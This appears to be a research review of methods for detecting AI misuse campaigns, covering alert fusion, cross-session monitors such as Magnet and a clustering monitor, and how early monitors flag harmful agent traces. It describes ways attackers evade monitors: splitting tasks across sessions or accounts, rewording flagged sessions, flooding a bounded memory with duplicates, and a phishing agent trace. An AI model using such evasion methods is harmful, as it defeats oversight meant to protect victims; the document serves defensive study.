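Ranking cases by how many detectors flag them can put them in the wrong order. Gu, Cárdenas and Lee tested three intrusion detectors on half an hour of web traffic from Georgia Tech, to which they had added attacks. They found that an alarm from PAYL alone, a detector that looks for unusual patterns of bytes, deserved priority over one raised by both of the other detectors but not PAYL.

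Their method doesn't need to assume the signals are independent if someone measures how often each combination of signals occurs. That takes a lot of data, since ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations. A developer has plenty of harmless accounts to count, but 100 known campaigns would leave most combinations without a single example.

A weighted sum needs fewer estimates, because each signal adds a fixed number of points regardless of the other signals. If the points are logarithms of likelihood ratios, adding them is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the sum also relies on the signals being independent. The weights can come from judgement or regression, but unless they allow for signals that share a cause, the sum will count that cause more than once.

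BotHunter, a 2007 program that detects hijacked computers, combines a weighted sum of signals with minimum conditions. In *BotHunter*, Gu, Porras and colleagues assigned about 0.09 points to a scan from outside, 0.28 to a known method of breaking in, and 0.34 to each of three kinds of outgoing traffic that suggest infection, such as contact with a criminal's server. The program raises an alarm only if it finds evidence of a break-in plus one of these kinds of outgoing traffic, or at least two of the three kinds. Scans and attempted break-ins aren't enough by themselves because they hit most networks constantly.

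BotHunter's designers expected infections to follow a typical sequence but did not require a strict order. Their detectors rarely caught every step, and hours could pass between the break-in and the outward signs. They still had to decide when old evidence should expire. In one test, a slow infection lasted longer than BotHunter's four-minute window, so the program reported it as two infections. With a ten-minute window, it reported one. A developer who monitors accounts faces the same choice over weeks. With a short window, the developer could miss the link between a thief's tool building and his later attack, but a long window gives an innocent user more time to accumulate suspicious coincidences.

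### HOLMES and the use of stages in fusion

In network security, finding which alerts belong to the same attack is called alert correlation. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) write in *HOLMES* that many commercial systems rely on readily available details such as timestamps. They argue that timestamps do not capture the relationships between steps that may be weeks apart on different machines. Their system links alerts by the flow of information between programs and files, then scores each group of linked alerts by the attack stages it covers.

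HOLMES divides an intrusion into seven stages, from the initial compromise to the removal of traces. It searches a computer's activity log for techniques that belong to each stage, most of them drawn from ATT&CK. A program that reads a sensitive file counts as internal reconnaissance only if information has flowed to it from a process that HOLMES has already marked as compromised. This condition excludes many ordinary programs that read the same files.

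Each stage receives the severity of the worst technique found in it, from 2 for low to 10 for critical. A stage with no evidence receives 1. HOLMES then multiplies the severities, with slightly more weight on later stages:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{7} S_i^{w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{10+i}{10}$$

Multiplying severity scores across stages favors attacks that cover several stages. Without the weights, one critical technique (severity 10) gives a product of 10, while medium techniques (severity 6) in three stages give 216. The corresponding sums are much closer, at 16 and 22. In experiments on training data, a weighted product separated attacks from harmless activity better than a weighted sum did. A missing stage counts as 1 and leaves the product unchanged, so HOLMES can detect an attack without evidence of every step.

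The researchers tested HOLMES on nine attacks that a professional team had staged for DARPA, the US military's research agency. In one of them, a user visited a malicious website, which put a hidden program on his computer. The attacker explored the machine, copied out a confidential file and deleted the program. Applying the formula after each stage gives these scores:

| Stage reached | Severity | Score so far |
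|---|---:|---:|
| Initial compromise | 10 | 13 |
| Foothold | 6 | 108 |
| Internal reconnaissance | 8 | 1,987 |
| Theft of data | 8 | 55,342 |
| Removal of traces | 6 | 1,163,881 |

No harmless activity in the test scored above 338, and the lowest-scoring attack, which was incomplete and did no damage, scored 608. Any threshold between those scores separates the two groups, but the researchers found that range from the same data. A two-week live test is better evidence, because they set the threshold at 1,378 beforehand and did not know what attacks to expect. They observed no missed attacks. At that threshold, the attack in the table would have set off the alarm during internal reconnaissance, before the theft, but the incomplete attack would not have set it off.

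The live test produced some false alarms. Administrators had logged in from addresses that HOLMES classed as untrusted, so it treated everything they did afterwards as connected to a possible break-in. The alerts shared an innocent cause, much as alerts from a penetration tester do. Milajerdi and colleagues proposed an exception for programs that check a user's identity at login. HOLMES raised no false alarms in a further two weeks of purely harmless activity.

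A model developer could borrow parts of this design. When an agent finds a password on one server and uses it on the next, both steps appear in its log, so the developer can link them as HOLMES would. In an ordinary chat, there may be little to connect two suspicious requests except the account they came from. If an attacker enters a network by several routes, HOLMES may build separate, unlinked groups of alerts. An attacker who spreads requests over several accounts could similarly keep each account's score low.

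### Anthropic's score for accounts

Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, rates the misuse of its models on a scale from 0 to 100. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe three components:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clear the user's hostile intent is, his technical skill, any outside intelligence about him, and his attempts to avoid detection.
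- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model can contribute to the harm and how the user reaches it. Agentic coding tools and programmatic access score highest because they can automate actions.
- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and human investigators.

The traditional formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add the components instead, and they give two scenarios to explain why. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give a risk of zero because he has no hostile intent, even though the model has made a dangerous tool. In the second, a user with clear criminal intent creates working malware but has no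 known victim. Multiplying would again give zero, even though a developer would want to notice him before he finds a victim.

The second scenario matters most for early warning, because a score that depends on known harm can't be used to warn anyone in advance. HOLMES also multiplies, but it gives a missing stage a value of 1 so that its absence doesn't make the whole score zero. The components are also broader than the scenarios suggest. Impact includes potential consequences, so malware without a known victim need not score zero for impact.

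Guru and colleagues acknowledge that ARiES measures how concerning a case of misuse is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A forecast would need estimates like those in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), which breaks attacks into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Those estimates concern types of attack, so a developer could not use them to predict what a particular account is about to do.

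Adding the points for threat, vulnerability and impact can give a harmless experimenter a high score. With no points for threat, a user could still reach 65, compared with an average of 46.8 for the banned accounts that Anthropic scored. Suppose a student in a hacking contest receives 5 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, while a criminal whom the model barely helps receives 30, 12 and 10. The student's total is 55 and the criminal's is 52. Multiplying the points instead would rank the criminal higher, with 3,600 to the student's 3,000. A professional tester could score even higher than the student, because technical skill adds to the threat component.

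This is partly deliberate, since Anthropic wants to notice accidental exploits and add safeguards. A high total is a reasonable basis for reviewing what the model produced, but a poor one for concluding that the user is an attacker. Anthropic had already banned every account in the published analysis, so their scores can't show how often harmless users would score as high. A developer could use the total to decide which cases to review and, like BotHunter, set a minimum condition for stronger action. For example, it could require clear evidence of intent before closing an account, whatever the total.

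### How the two approaches compare

Both approaches require estimates of how often campaigns and harmless users produce each signal. An ordered-stage method also requires data on how attackers move from one stage to the next and how long they take, which must come from campaigns with known dates. Fusion also requires data on how signals overlap, but developers can get most of that from their many ordinary accounts, so fusion is probably easier to set up with existing records.

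A stage tracker can lose a campaign when the attacker skips a step, works on two victims at once or does the next part elsewhere. A fused score can still detect the campaign in those cases, but it can also combine a year's unrelated coincidences into an alarm. A penetration tester triggers false alarms in both, because he follows the same sequence as an attacker and sets off the same signals.

A stage tracker usually becomes more certain only as the campaign advances, so waiting for more evidence leaves less lead time. Fusion can avoid some of that delay if different kinds of evidence are available at the same time. For example, a stolen payment card, a known criminal's internet address and a request for evasive malware could all appear on the first day. If the signals come from different stages, though, they can't be combined until the campaign has reached those stages.

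An early alarm based on combined signals doesn't show how long the developer has to respond, so it makes sense to also estimate the attack's stage, as HOLMES does. In the Marlow Freight case, payment and network data might justify a review while the thief was still repairing his password stealer. Once his agent began to explore the firm's servers, the analyst would use the stage estimate to put his case ahead of those of people still writing code.

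## Experiments on detecting misuse spread over many sessions

If an attacker splits a task into pieces and runs each piece in a new session, a monitor that reads one session at a time cannot combine the signals from those pieces.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used hacking exercises to measure how splitting an attack across conversations affects detection. An AI supervisor was given the whole task and passed pieces of it, worded as ordinary engineering work, to agents that could not see one another's conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack, at a modest false-positive rate, when all the pieces were in a single conversation, but about 20% when they were in separate ones. By dividing the work this way, a supervisor model too weak to solve any of the exercises alone still solved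 about 37% of them.

Researchers have tried several ways of giving the monitor a longer memory. They staged all the attacks themselves, so their results can't show how often real attackers spread their work over many sessions.

### The same task in one session or several

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested whether splitting a task across sessions also makes models more willing to help. They gave nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI two harmful tasks, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon. An expert divided each task into steps, which the researchers delivered in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each in a new session. A new session could receive a finished product from an earlier one, but none of the conversation that led to it. They ran each combination of model, task and delivery 20 times, for a total of 1,080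 runs.

Another model scored the combined output against a checklist of eight items for phishing and six for the weapon. A run succeeded if its output met at least half the items. The average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% with a single conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures with separate sessions, which suggests that the models were less able to recognise the purpose.

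These averages combine very different results across models, and dividing the task made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Because meeting half the checklist counted as success, some successes were incomplete kits that an attacker would still have had to finish. The 37.4% is best read as how often an attacker got substantial help.

### Magnet's inventory of capabilities

Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained from the model. Experts first write a list of attacks and the components that each attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet merges a user's sessions with a logical OR, so a component counts as present if any session produced it:

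$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n$$

Here $v_j$ is the list of ones and zeros from session $j$, and $V$ is the user's inventory. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the components of any listed attack.

Suppose that the experts' entry for phishing has four components: a page that captures passwords, a deceptive e-mail, instructions for putting the page online, and code for sending e-mail in bulk. The developer sets the threshold at three of the four. One user's week looks like this:

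| Session | What the model produced | Page | E-mail | Hosting | Sending code | Total so far |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | Login page that stores what visitors type | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuesday | Lasagne recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wednesday | Password-reset e-mail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thursday | New version of the login page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Friday | Steps for putting a page online | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

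Magnet flags the user on Friday. The recipe doesn't lower his total, whereas the stage tracker's estimate fell after each day of ordinary office work. The second login page doesn't raise his total.

But an honest web developer could do the same work in a week, since real websites also have login pages, password-reset e-mails and hosting. Narrower definitions would help, such as counting only pages that imitate another company's, but then the person who writes the list has to foresee how an attacker will make his page look ordinary. Magnet's inventory also has no equivalent of BotHunter's time window, so an honest designer's components keep adding up for as long as he uses the model.

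### How well Magnet did

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. One judged each session separately. The other kept only the 20 messages from the user's history that were most similar to descriptions of known attacks, then gave them to a model for a single verdict. All three used the same underlying language model.

The researchers ranked the detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

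$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Judging each session separately gave 96.2% precision and 44.6% recall, which means it missed more than half the attacks. Their ordinary average is 70.4%, but F1 is 61.0%, closer to the lower figure.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Session by session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
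| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Isak and Dressman call the test set balanced, and their percentages fit 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. The last two columns and Magnet's precision are calculated from that split. They show that nearly all of the improvement came from looking across sessions at all. Magnet detected five more attacks than the compressed history did and raised one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be chance.

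Six false alarms among 168 harmless cases is a false-positive rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the developer in the earlier example, with a million accounts and 100 campaigns, would flag about 35,700 harmless accounts while finding 75 campaigns.

The real rate could be better or worse, because the harmless cases were an unusual mixture of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and failed attacks from the researchers' own runs. Failed attacks probably resemble successful ones more than ordinary conversations do, so they make the test harder. But flagging a failed attack counts as a mistake in this test, even though a developer looking for early warning would want to know about someone who had tried to build a phishing kit and failed.

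The researchers' definition of an attack may also favour Magnet. They counted a run as successful if its output met half of a checklist, and Magnet flags a user whose output meets part of a similar list. Different models did the labelling and the detecting, which removes one source of bias, but the two lists are still similar.

Magnet can detect only attacks that someone has already broken into components, as Isak and Dressman acknowledge. Both test scenarios had been broken down this way, so the 75% recall does not apply to attacks that haven't been. Only the phishing scenario concerned computers, and it ended before anyone entered a victim's network, so a developer can't infer from it how well Magnet would detect an agent that moves between servers.

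### Filler and duplicates

An attacker who suspects that someone is reading his history can hide harmful sessions among harmless ones. Isak and Dressman added more and more harmless sessions to the attacks and found that all three detectors still worked fairly well. They say in their introduction that this dilution weakened the compressed history, but in their results section they describe the detectors as "relatively invariant" to it.

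Duplicates were more of a problem. The researchers took 100 attacks, repeated the messages of one session up to 25 times, and measured recall again:

| Copies | Compressed history | Magnet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The two detectors tied at five copies, and the compressed history led by nine points at fifteen, but its recall fell sharply at twenty. This drop is expected because the memory has 20 places, so twenty copies of one suspicious message can fill it and push out the rest of the attack. The variation before that point is probably noise, because with 100 attacks a rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points.

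Magnet's OR rule protects it from this trick. Deleting exact copies before ranking the messages could give a bounded memory much of the same protection, but reworded copies would be harder to remove.

### What a limited memory should keep

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea behind the compressed history more directly in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They built a benchmark of 50 biology and 15 cybersecurity questions that weak models got wrong and at least one safety-trained model refused to answer. They used a weak model to split each question into smaller, innocent-looking ones, then tested whether a monitor could tell these from similar fragments of questions that models answer freely.

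They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, scored 0.60 on single fragments and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. Training the classifier on examples of each raised its scores to 0.76 on fragments and 0.89 on jailbreaks. Even with that training, it was still weak at detecting this kind of attack from one fragment at a time.

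The researchers then had the monitor classify users instead of individual prompts. For each simulated user, they drew between 10 and 400 prompts and kept the 30 that the trained classifier rated most suspicious. A model then labelled the user harmful or harmless based on those prompts together. With Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Seeing more of a user's prompts seems to help little if the model can't work out how they relate to each other.

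Keeping the most suspicious prompts in a monitor's memory worked better than keeping the latest ones, because an attacker can push harmful prompts out of a recent-history window by sending harmless ones. But enough harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every monitor tested, because some of them look suspicious and accumulate in memory. Suppose one harmless prompt in 20 looks suspicious. An innocent user with 40 prompts then has about two such prompts in the monitor's memory. An innocent user with 400 has about 20, and that record starts to resemble an attacker's.

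*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared using a limited memory with reading everything. Its benchmark has 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless cases and 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each attack contains an average of about four harmful messages, surrounded by ordinary work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the cases one session at a time, with the full log of every session, and with a memory of up to 50 entries that favours surprising messages.

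In a harder version of the test, another model reworded the sessions that the session-by-session judge had flagged, until they passed or it had made six attempts. It had to preserve concrete details such as file paths and web addresses.

| What the judge reads | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary cases flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless cases flagged (of 14) |
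|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50-entry memory | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The judge did worse when it read the full log than when it read a selection. The longest log took up less than 15% of the text that the model could accept, so nothing was cut off. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that the few oddities were surrounded by a long record of apparently authorised work, so the judge did not flag them. After the rewording, the judge reading the full log caught five attacks that the session-by-session judge missed, but it missed six that the session-by-session judge caught.

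The session-by-session judge flagged all of the original attacks, but this is less impressive because it also flagged 12 of the 28 harmless cases. Since the judge could flag the original attacks from single sessions, only the reworded version really tested whether an attack is invisible within any one session.

Azarafrooz advises treating all the figures as directional, because there were so few cases that the uncertainty is larger than most of the differences. All the readers came from one model family, and a program generated the cases from scripts. The judge also received a short policy for each case, stating for example that a customer-support agent may not share credentials. A company that deploys such an agent can write that policy, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would find it much harder to write one, because a user may legitimately be doing almost anything.

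Isak and Dressman based their compressed history on Azarafrooz's memory, but theirs holds 20 messages instead of 50 and ranks them by similarity to known attacks rather than by surprise. Magnet's narrow win over this version therefore doesn't show that Magnet would beat Azarafrooz's original.

### Intent or accumulated capability

Azarafrooz thinks a monitor should infer a user's intentions from their prompts, while Isak and Dressman think it should record the capabilities the model has given the user.

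Azarafrooz's case is partly about time. A request to summarise a file of passwords and send the summary to an outside address is a plan for theft, and it exists before any data moves. Security tools that read event logs find out afterwards. Azarafrooz supports this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let $G$ be the attacker's goal, $P$ his prompts, $E$ what the agent does and $L$ the resulting log. If each depends only on the one before it, then

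$$I(G;P) \ge I(G;E) \ge I(G;L),$$

where $I(G;P)$ measures how much the prompts reduce uncertainty about the goal. Each later step can lose information about the goal but never add any.

The assumption often fails in an intrusion, though the mathematics is right. At Marlow Freight, the thief told his agent to map the network it was connected to. An employee could have typed the same words. The results contained the firm's server names and showed the agent using a clerk's password, which was not in the prompt. The thief had chosen that network before he wrote the prompt, so his goal affected the results separately from the prompt, and the results can contain more information about that goal than the prompt does. The inequality also describes what a perfect reader could extract, whereas a real monitor may learn more from code that plainly copies browser passwords than from the vague request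 that produced it.

Isak and Dressman argue mainly that prompts are easy to disguise. A user can call himself a student or describe an attack as an authorised exercise, and if a monitor relies on his account of himself, that account is all he has to fake. The product is harder to disguise because he needs it to work.

Azarafrooz's own experiment supports them on this point. The rewriting changed how the users described their work but left the concrete details alone, and both the session-by-session judge and the full-log judge lost roughly half their detections. The experiment did not test a monitor that reads outputs, so it shows that intent is a weak signal but does not measure how well capability would work as one.

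Tracking capability has its own drawbacks. Magnet counts a component only after the model has produced it, so a user who reaches a threshold of three already has three components. If the model refuses ten requests for malware, Magnet adds nothing to the inventory, although ten refusals are good evidence of what the user wants. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, lists repeated attempts to get around refusals among the forms of misuse that operators should monitor. Telling a penetration tester from a criminal also still requires evidence of intent, such as a purpose stated in a prompt or permission given in a signed contract.

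Isak and Dressman want to keep intent as a separate signal that a developer can compare with capability, and they object to merging the two into one verdict. That seems right for early warning, because a single score could be the same for two users who need different responses. A user who shows clear hostile intent but has no components might justify a closer look while there is still plenty of time. If another user has most of a phishing kit but shows no sign of hostility, the developer might need to ask about his work.

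No experiment has isolated the effect of reading prompts versus outputs. Magnet and the compressed history differ in what they read, but also in how they store and combine evidence. A cleaner test would apply Magnet's OR rule separately to the prompts and outputs of the same sessions and compare the errors.

### Attackers with several accounts

Magnet and the 2025 benchmark both assume that the developer can tie all of an attacker's sessions to one user. If the phishing user in the example had opened a new account each day, each inventory would have held at most one component. Isak and Dressman leave this problem to future work and suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address. In the 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues reply that opening new accounts takes time and money, and that frequent switching may itself look odd. These obstacles would be smaller for a criminal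 with a supply of stolen accounts.

The system in the 2026 study by Brown and colleagues fuses signals across accounts by grouping requests by content, regardless of who sent them. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier conversations. The system keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster. If the request itself looks suspicious, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

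The researchers hid the attacks in 10 or 100 times as much harmless traffic. With 10 times as much, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns, with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something) of 2.4% to 3.1%. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a false-positive rate of 2.7%. With 100 times as much, detection became harder for both monitors, but the clustering monitor kept its advantage, catching 66% of campaigns compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. One such mixture contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a 1.5% rate would mean interrupting about 400 harmless conversations.

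A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. An attacker might rephrase the refused request or do without it, so the catch rate is an upper limit on the share of campaigns the monitor would stop.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the system, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments. Changing names and vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous entries also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made the system compare each request with a group of related clusters and remove duplicate entries.

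In testing, the monitor unexpectedly became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts accumulated across sessions, because the testers kept reusing variants of whatever had nearly worked. Such reuse gives defenders another chance to catch an attacker, as it did at Lockheed Martin. More material within a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand words.

Grouping requests by content could make unrelated users look like one attacker. This experiment could not expose that weakness because its harmless traffic consisted of coding and web tasks, while its attacks were hacking contest exercises, which the monitor's rules prohibited for the purpose of the test. On a real service, hundreds of students may attempt the same contest in the same week, and their requests for pieces of an attack would fall into one cluster spanning many accounts. Penetration testers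 who use the same methods on different clients could produce a similar cluster. Before treating such a cluster as one attacker, a developer would want a link that doesn't depend on content, such as a shared payment card.

### No test of stage tracking yet

None of these monitors compares events with an expected sequence of stages. In the phishing example, the same five sessions in any other order would leave the same inventory, because the result of an OR doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. The 2025 benchmark sorts a user's prompts by suspicion, and Azarafrooz's memory also reaches the judge in order of rank instead of time. Azarafrooz's full-log judge receives the messages in chronological order, so the sequence could affect its verdict, but the experiment did not measure this. The 2026 study uses stages only to describe how far an attack had gone when the monitor detected it. All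 of the experiments are therefore closer to signal fusion than to stage tracking. None runs a stage tracker on the same data, and a direct comparison of the two approaches may not exist yet.

Azarafrooz's benchmark comes closest to allowing a test of how early a monitor would raise the alarm, since it labels the stage of each harmful message and 22 of the 26 attacks cover at least two stages. Its current scoring can't measure this, however. Azarafrooz reports a separate rate for attacks detected before the final harmful action, but once a judge flags a case, the scoring marks every harmful message in it as detected, including the earliest. The rate is therefore identical to the overall detection rate for every judge, even the full-log judge, which gives its verdict only after all the messages have arrived.

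Hand-written templates set the plan for each attack, and nine of the 26 attacks follow the stages in sequence with harmless gaps between them. A stage tracker built on the same sequence would probably do well on those nine, but it might do worse against a real attacker, who could skip a stage or use another model for it.

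## Experiments on how early monitors raise the alarm

A monitor can separate harmful logs from harmless ones almost perfectly and still warn too late. Researchers usually score each log by its most suspicious message, then calculate the AUC, the chance that a harmful log outscores a harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives 10 out of 10 to the last message in a phishing run, in which the agent reports that it has finished, and 1 to every earlier message. If no harmless log scores above 5, the AUC is a perfect 1 even though the alarm comes after the theft.

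To measure timing, researchers first have to decide which moments count as good ones, and they don't agree.

### Rewarding the earliest flag

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built a monitor that rereads the conversation after each new request. It estimates the probability that the requests so far serve a harmful goal and stops the conversation once that probability passes a threshold. The agent portion of their data contains 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless tasks. They tested ten models as the monitor. A small model did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, if its prompt contained worked examples or told it to reason step by step.

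Each harmful task is marked at the request that makes the goal achievable. A flag at or before that request counts as a success, and a later one as a miss. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a flag on the first request therefore earns full credit. Only false alarms on harmless conversations count against a monitor that flags too early.

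In their 2026 study of attacks split across accounts, Brown and colleagues also treat earlier detection as better, and they measure it by counting the attacker's turns before the first flag. When an attack was split up within one conversation, an ordinary monitor caught it, on average, when the attacker was just obtaining access. If the pieces were in separate conversations, the attacker could carry out essentially the whole exploit before the monitor flagged it. The clustering monitor caught these attacks about 30% sooner than the ordinary one.

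An average like this can mislead if it leaves out the attacks that a monitor missed. *DeepContext* (2026) reports that its own detector needed 4.24 turns on average to detect an attack, while Qwen3Guard needed fewer. But Qwen3Guard had poor recall, probably because it caught mainly attacks that were obvious from a single message. Brown and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring a missed attack as if the monitor had caught it at the end.

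### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues object to rewarding the earliest flag because a monitor that interrupts an agent at the first message disrupts a lot of legitimate work. They give credit only if the first flag falls within a harm window, which they define by three points in a trace (the full log of one agent run):

- $E$, the evidence onset, is the first message in which the agent commits to something harmful in itself.
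- $O$, the goal onset, is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal.
- $O_{\text{exec}}$, the execution onset, is the first tool call at or after $O$, which carries out that goal.

If $t^*$ is the position of the monitor's first flag, the interval metric is the share of harmful traces in which

$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}.$$

One trace in the benchmark follows a phishing attack on a fictional company, InnovateCorp. The trace has 72 messages, numbered from 0, with some unrelated harmless requests mixed in.

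| Message | Event | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 14 | The agent drafts an e-mail to trick staff into sending their passwords | early |
| 24 | The user asks it to send the e-mail | early |
| 25 | The agent commits to sending it ($E$) | in the window |
| 32 | Phishing e-mails go out | in the window |
| 41–44 | The agent collects passwords from the replies | in the window |
| 51 | It logs in to the company's portal as an employee | in the window |
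| 67 | It announces that it will mail stolen financial data to the attacker ($O$) | in the window |
| 68 | It mails the data ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | in the window |
| 71 | It reports that it has finished | late |

The draft counts as preparation because a phishing e-mail that nobody sends harms nobody.

The harm window differs from lead time, which is measured from the flag to the first serious harm. A flag at message 67 gets full credit, although by then the attacker has stolen passwords and broken into an employee's account. If the break-in is the first serious harm, that flag has a negative lead time. A flag at message 14 gets no credit, although it comes 18 messages before the first phishing e-mail goes out.

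### What the monitors caught, and when

The benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic traces. For the decomposition attacks, Pramod and colleagues started from the task lists of Chen and colleagues, which contain only the user's requests, and had the model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and invent the results of the agent's tool calls. The benchmark also covers prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction hidden in content such as an e-mail hijacks an innocent user's agent. In those traces the harm window is usually two messages long, compared with a median of ten for decomposition.

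They tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them prompts that ask a language model to rate each new message from 1 to 10. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless traces. In the main comparison, which also used Gemma 4 as the monitor, the monitors caught 78% to 96% of the harmful decomposition traces, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the other first flags came before the window.

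The four prompts from Chen and colleagues that included worked examples could not meet the 10% limit, because they gave the maximum score to between 10% and 31% of harmless traces.

The best in-window results are also optimistic, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the traces they were scoring. A higher threshold can improve the interval metric by making a monitor slower. Suppose a monitor gives the phishing draft a 6 and the commitment to send it an 8. With a threshold of 5 the first flag comes at message 14 and earns nothing, while with a threshold of 7 it comes at message 25 and earns full credit. When the researchers instead fixed thresholds beforehand on a separate set of harmless traces, several monitors did much worse:

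| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmless traces flagged | Harmful: early | Harmful: in window | Harmful: late or never | In window, best threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious quotes that a first model call picked out of the log | 8% | 52% | 38% | 10% | 50% |
| Whole log; agent's latest action (adapted from Chen) | 8% | 59% | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| Agent's current message only | 9% | 44% | 33% | 23% | 33% |
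| Whole log; agent's latest action (the researchers' own prompt) | 13% | 74% | 21% | 5% | 43% |
| Whole log; overall intent | 8% | 89% | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| User's requests and tool results; overall intent (Chen) | 10% | 91% | 3% | 7% | 14% |

By the interval metric, the quote-based monitor is the best of the six and Chen's original prompt is the worst. The order changes if any flag up to the end of the window counts, which is close to Chen's own rule. The researchers' own action prompt then comes first with 95%, though it also raises the most false alarms. Chen's prompt is second with 93%, and the quote-based monitor is fifth with 90%. The monitor that reads only the current message scores reasonably well by the interval metric, but it misses far more attacks than the others.

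### A few messages of grace

Some of these differences depend on a single message. The overall-intent monitor scores the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flags the request that the agent is about to accept. In the phishing trace, that request is message 24, one message too early to earn credit. Starting the credit window one message earlier raises this monitor's best result from 17% to 39%.

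Pramod and colleagues compared five monitors and found that a grace period of four messages raised their best results by 14 to 27 percentage points without changing their order. The quote-based monitor reached 63%. With a grace period of sixteen messages, all five were between 70% and 86%. In the phishing trace, a four-message grace period would start the window at message 21, which is still too late to include the draft, while a sixteen-message period would include it by starting the window at message 9.

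Many of the early flags come shortly before the window opens, but a long grace period mostly removes the distinction the metric was meant to make. Someone still has to decide whether a flag on the draft is a mistake.

### Are early flags errors or warnings?

Pramod and colleagues examined 21 flags that came more than one message before the window. In 18 of them, the agent was doing preparatory work, such as drafting the phishing message, searching for a target's credentials or profiling a private person. In two, it was already doing something harmful, so the label was a little late. The remaining flag had no harmful content to justify it. They conclude that the metric makes the monitors look worse calibrated than they are, although 21 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

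*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) also gives no credit for early flags. This is easier to defend in its benchmark, where coding agents work on a legitimate task until, at a labelled step, they do something like copying out secrets, and the earlier steps are not preparation for anything. A detector with 847 fixed patterns caught 86% of the bad runs, but only 23% of those detections came within three steps of the labelled one, about what random timing would give. On average it fired five steps too soon. It also flagged 78% of the clean runs, so its early flags were mostly noise.

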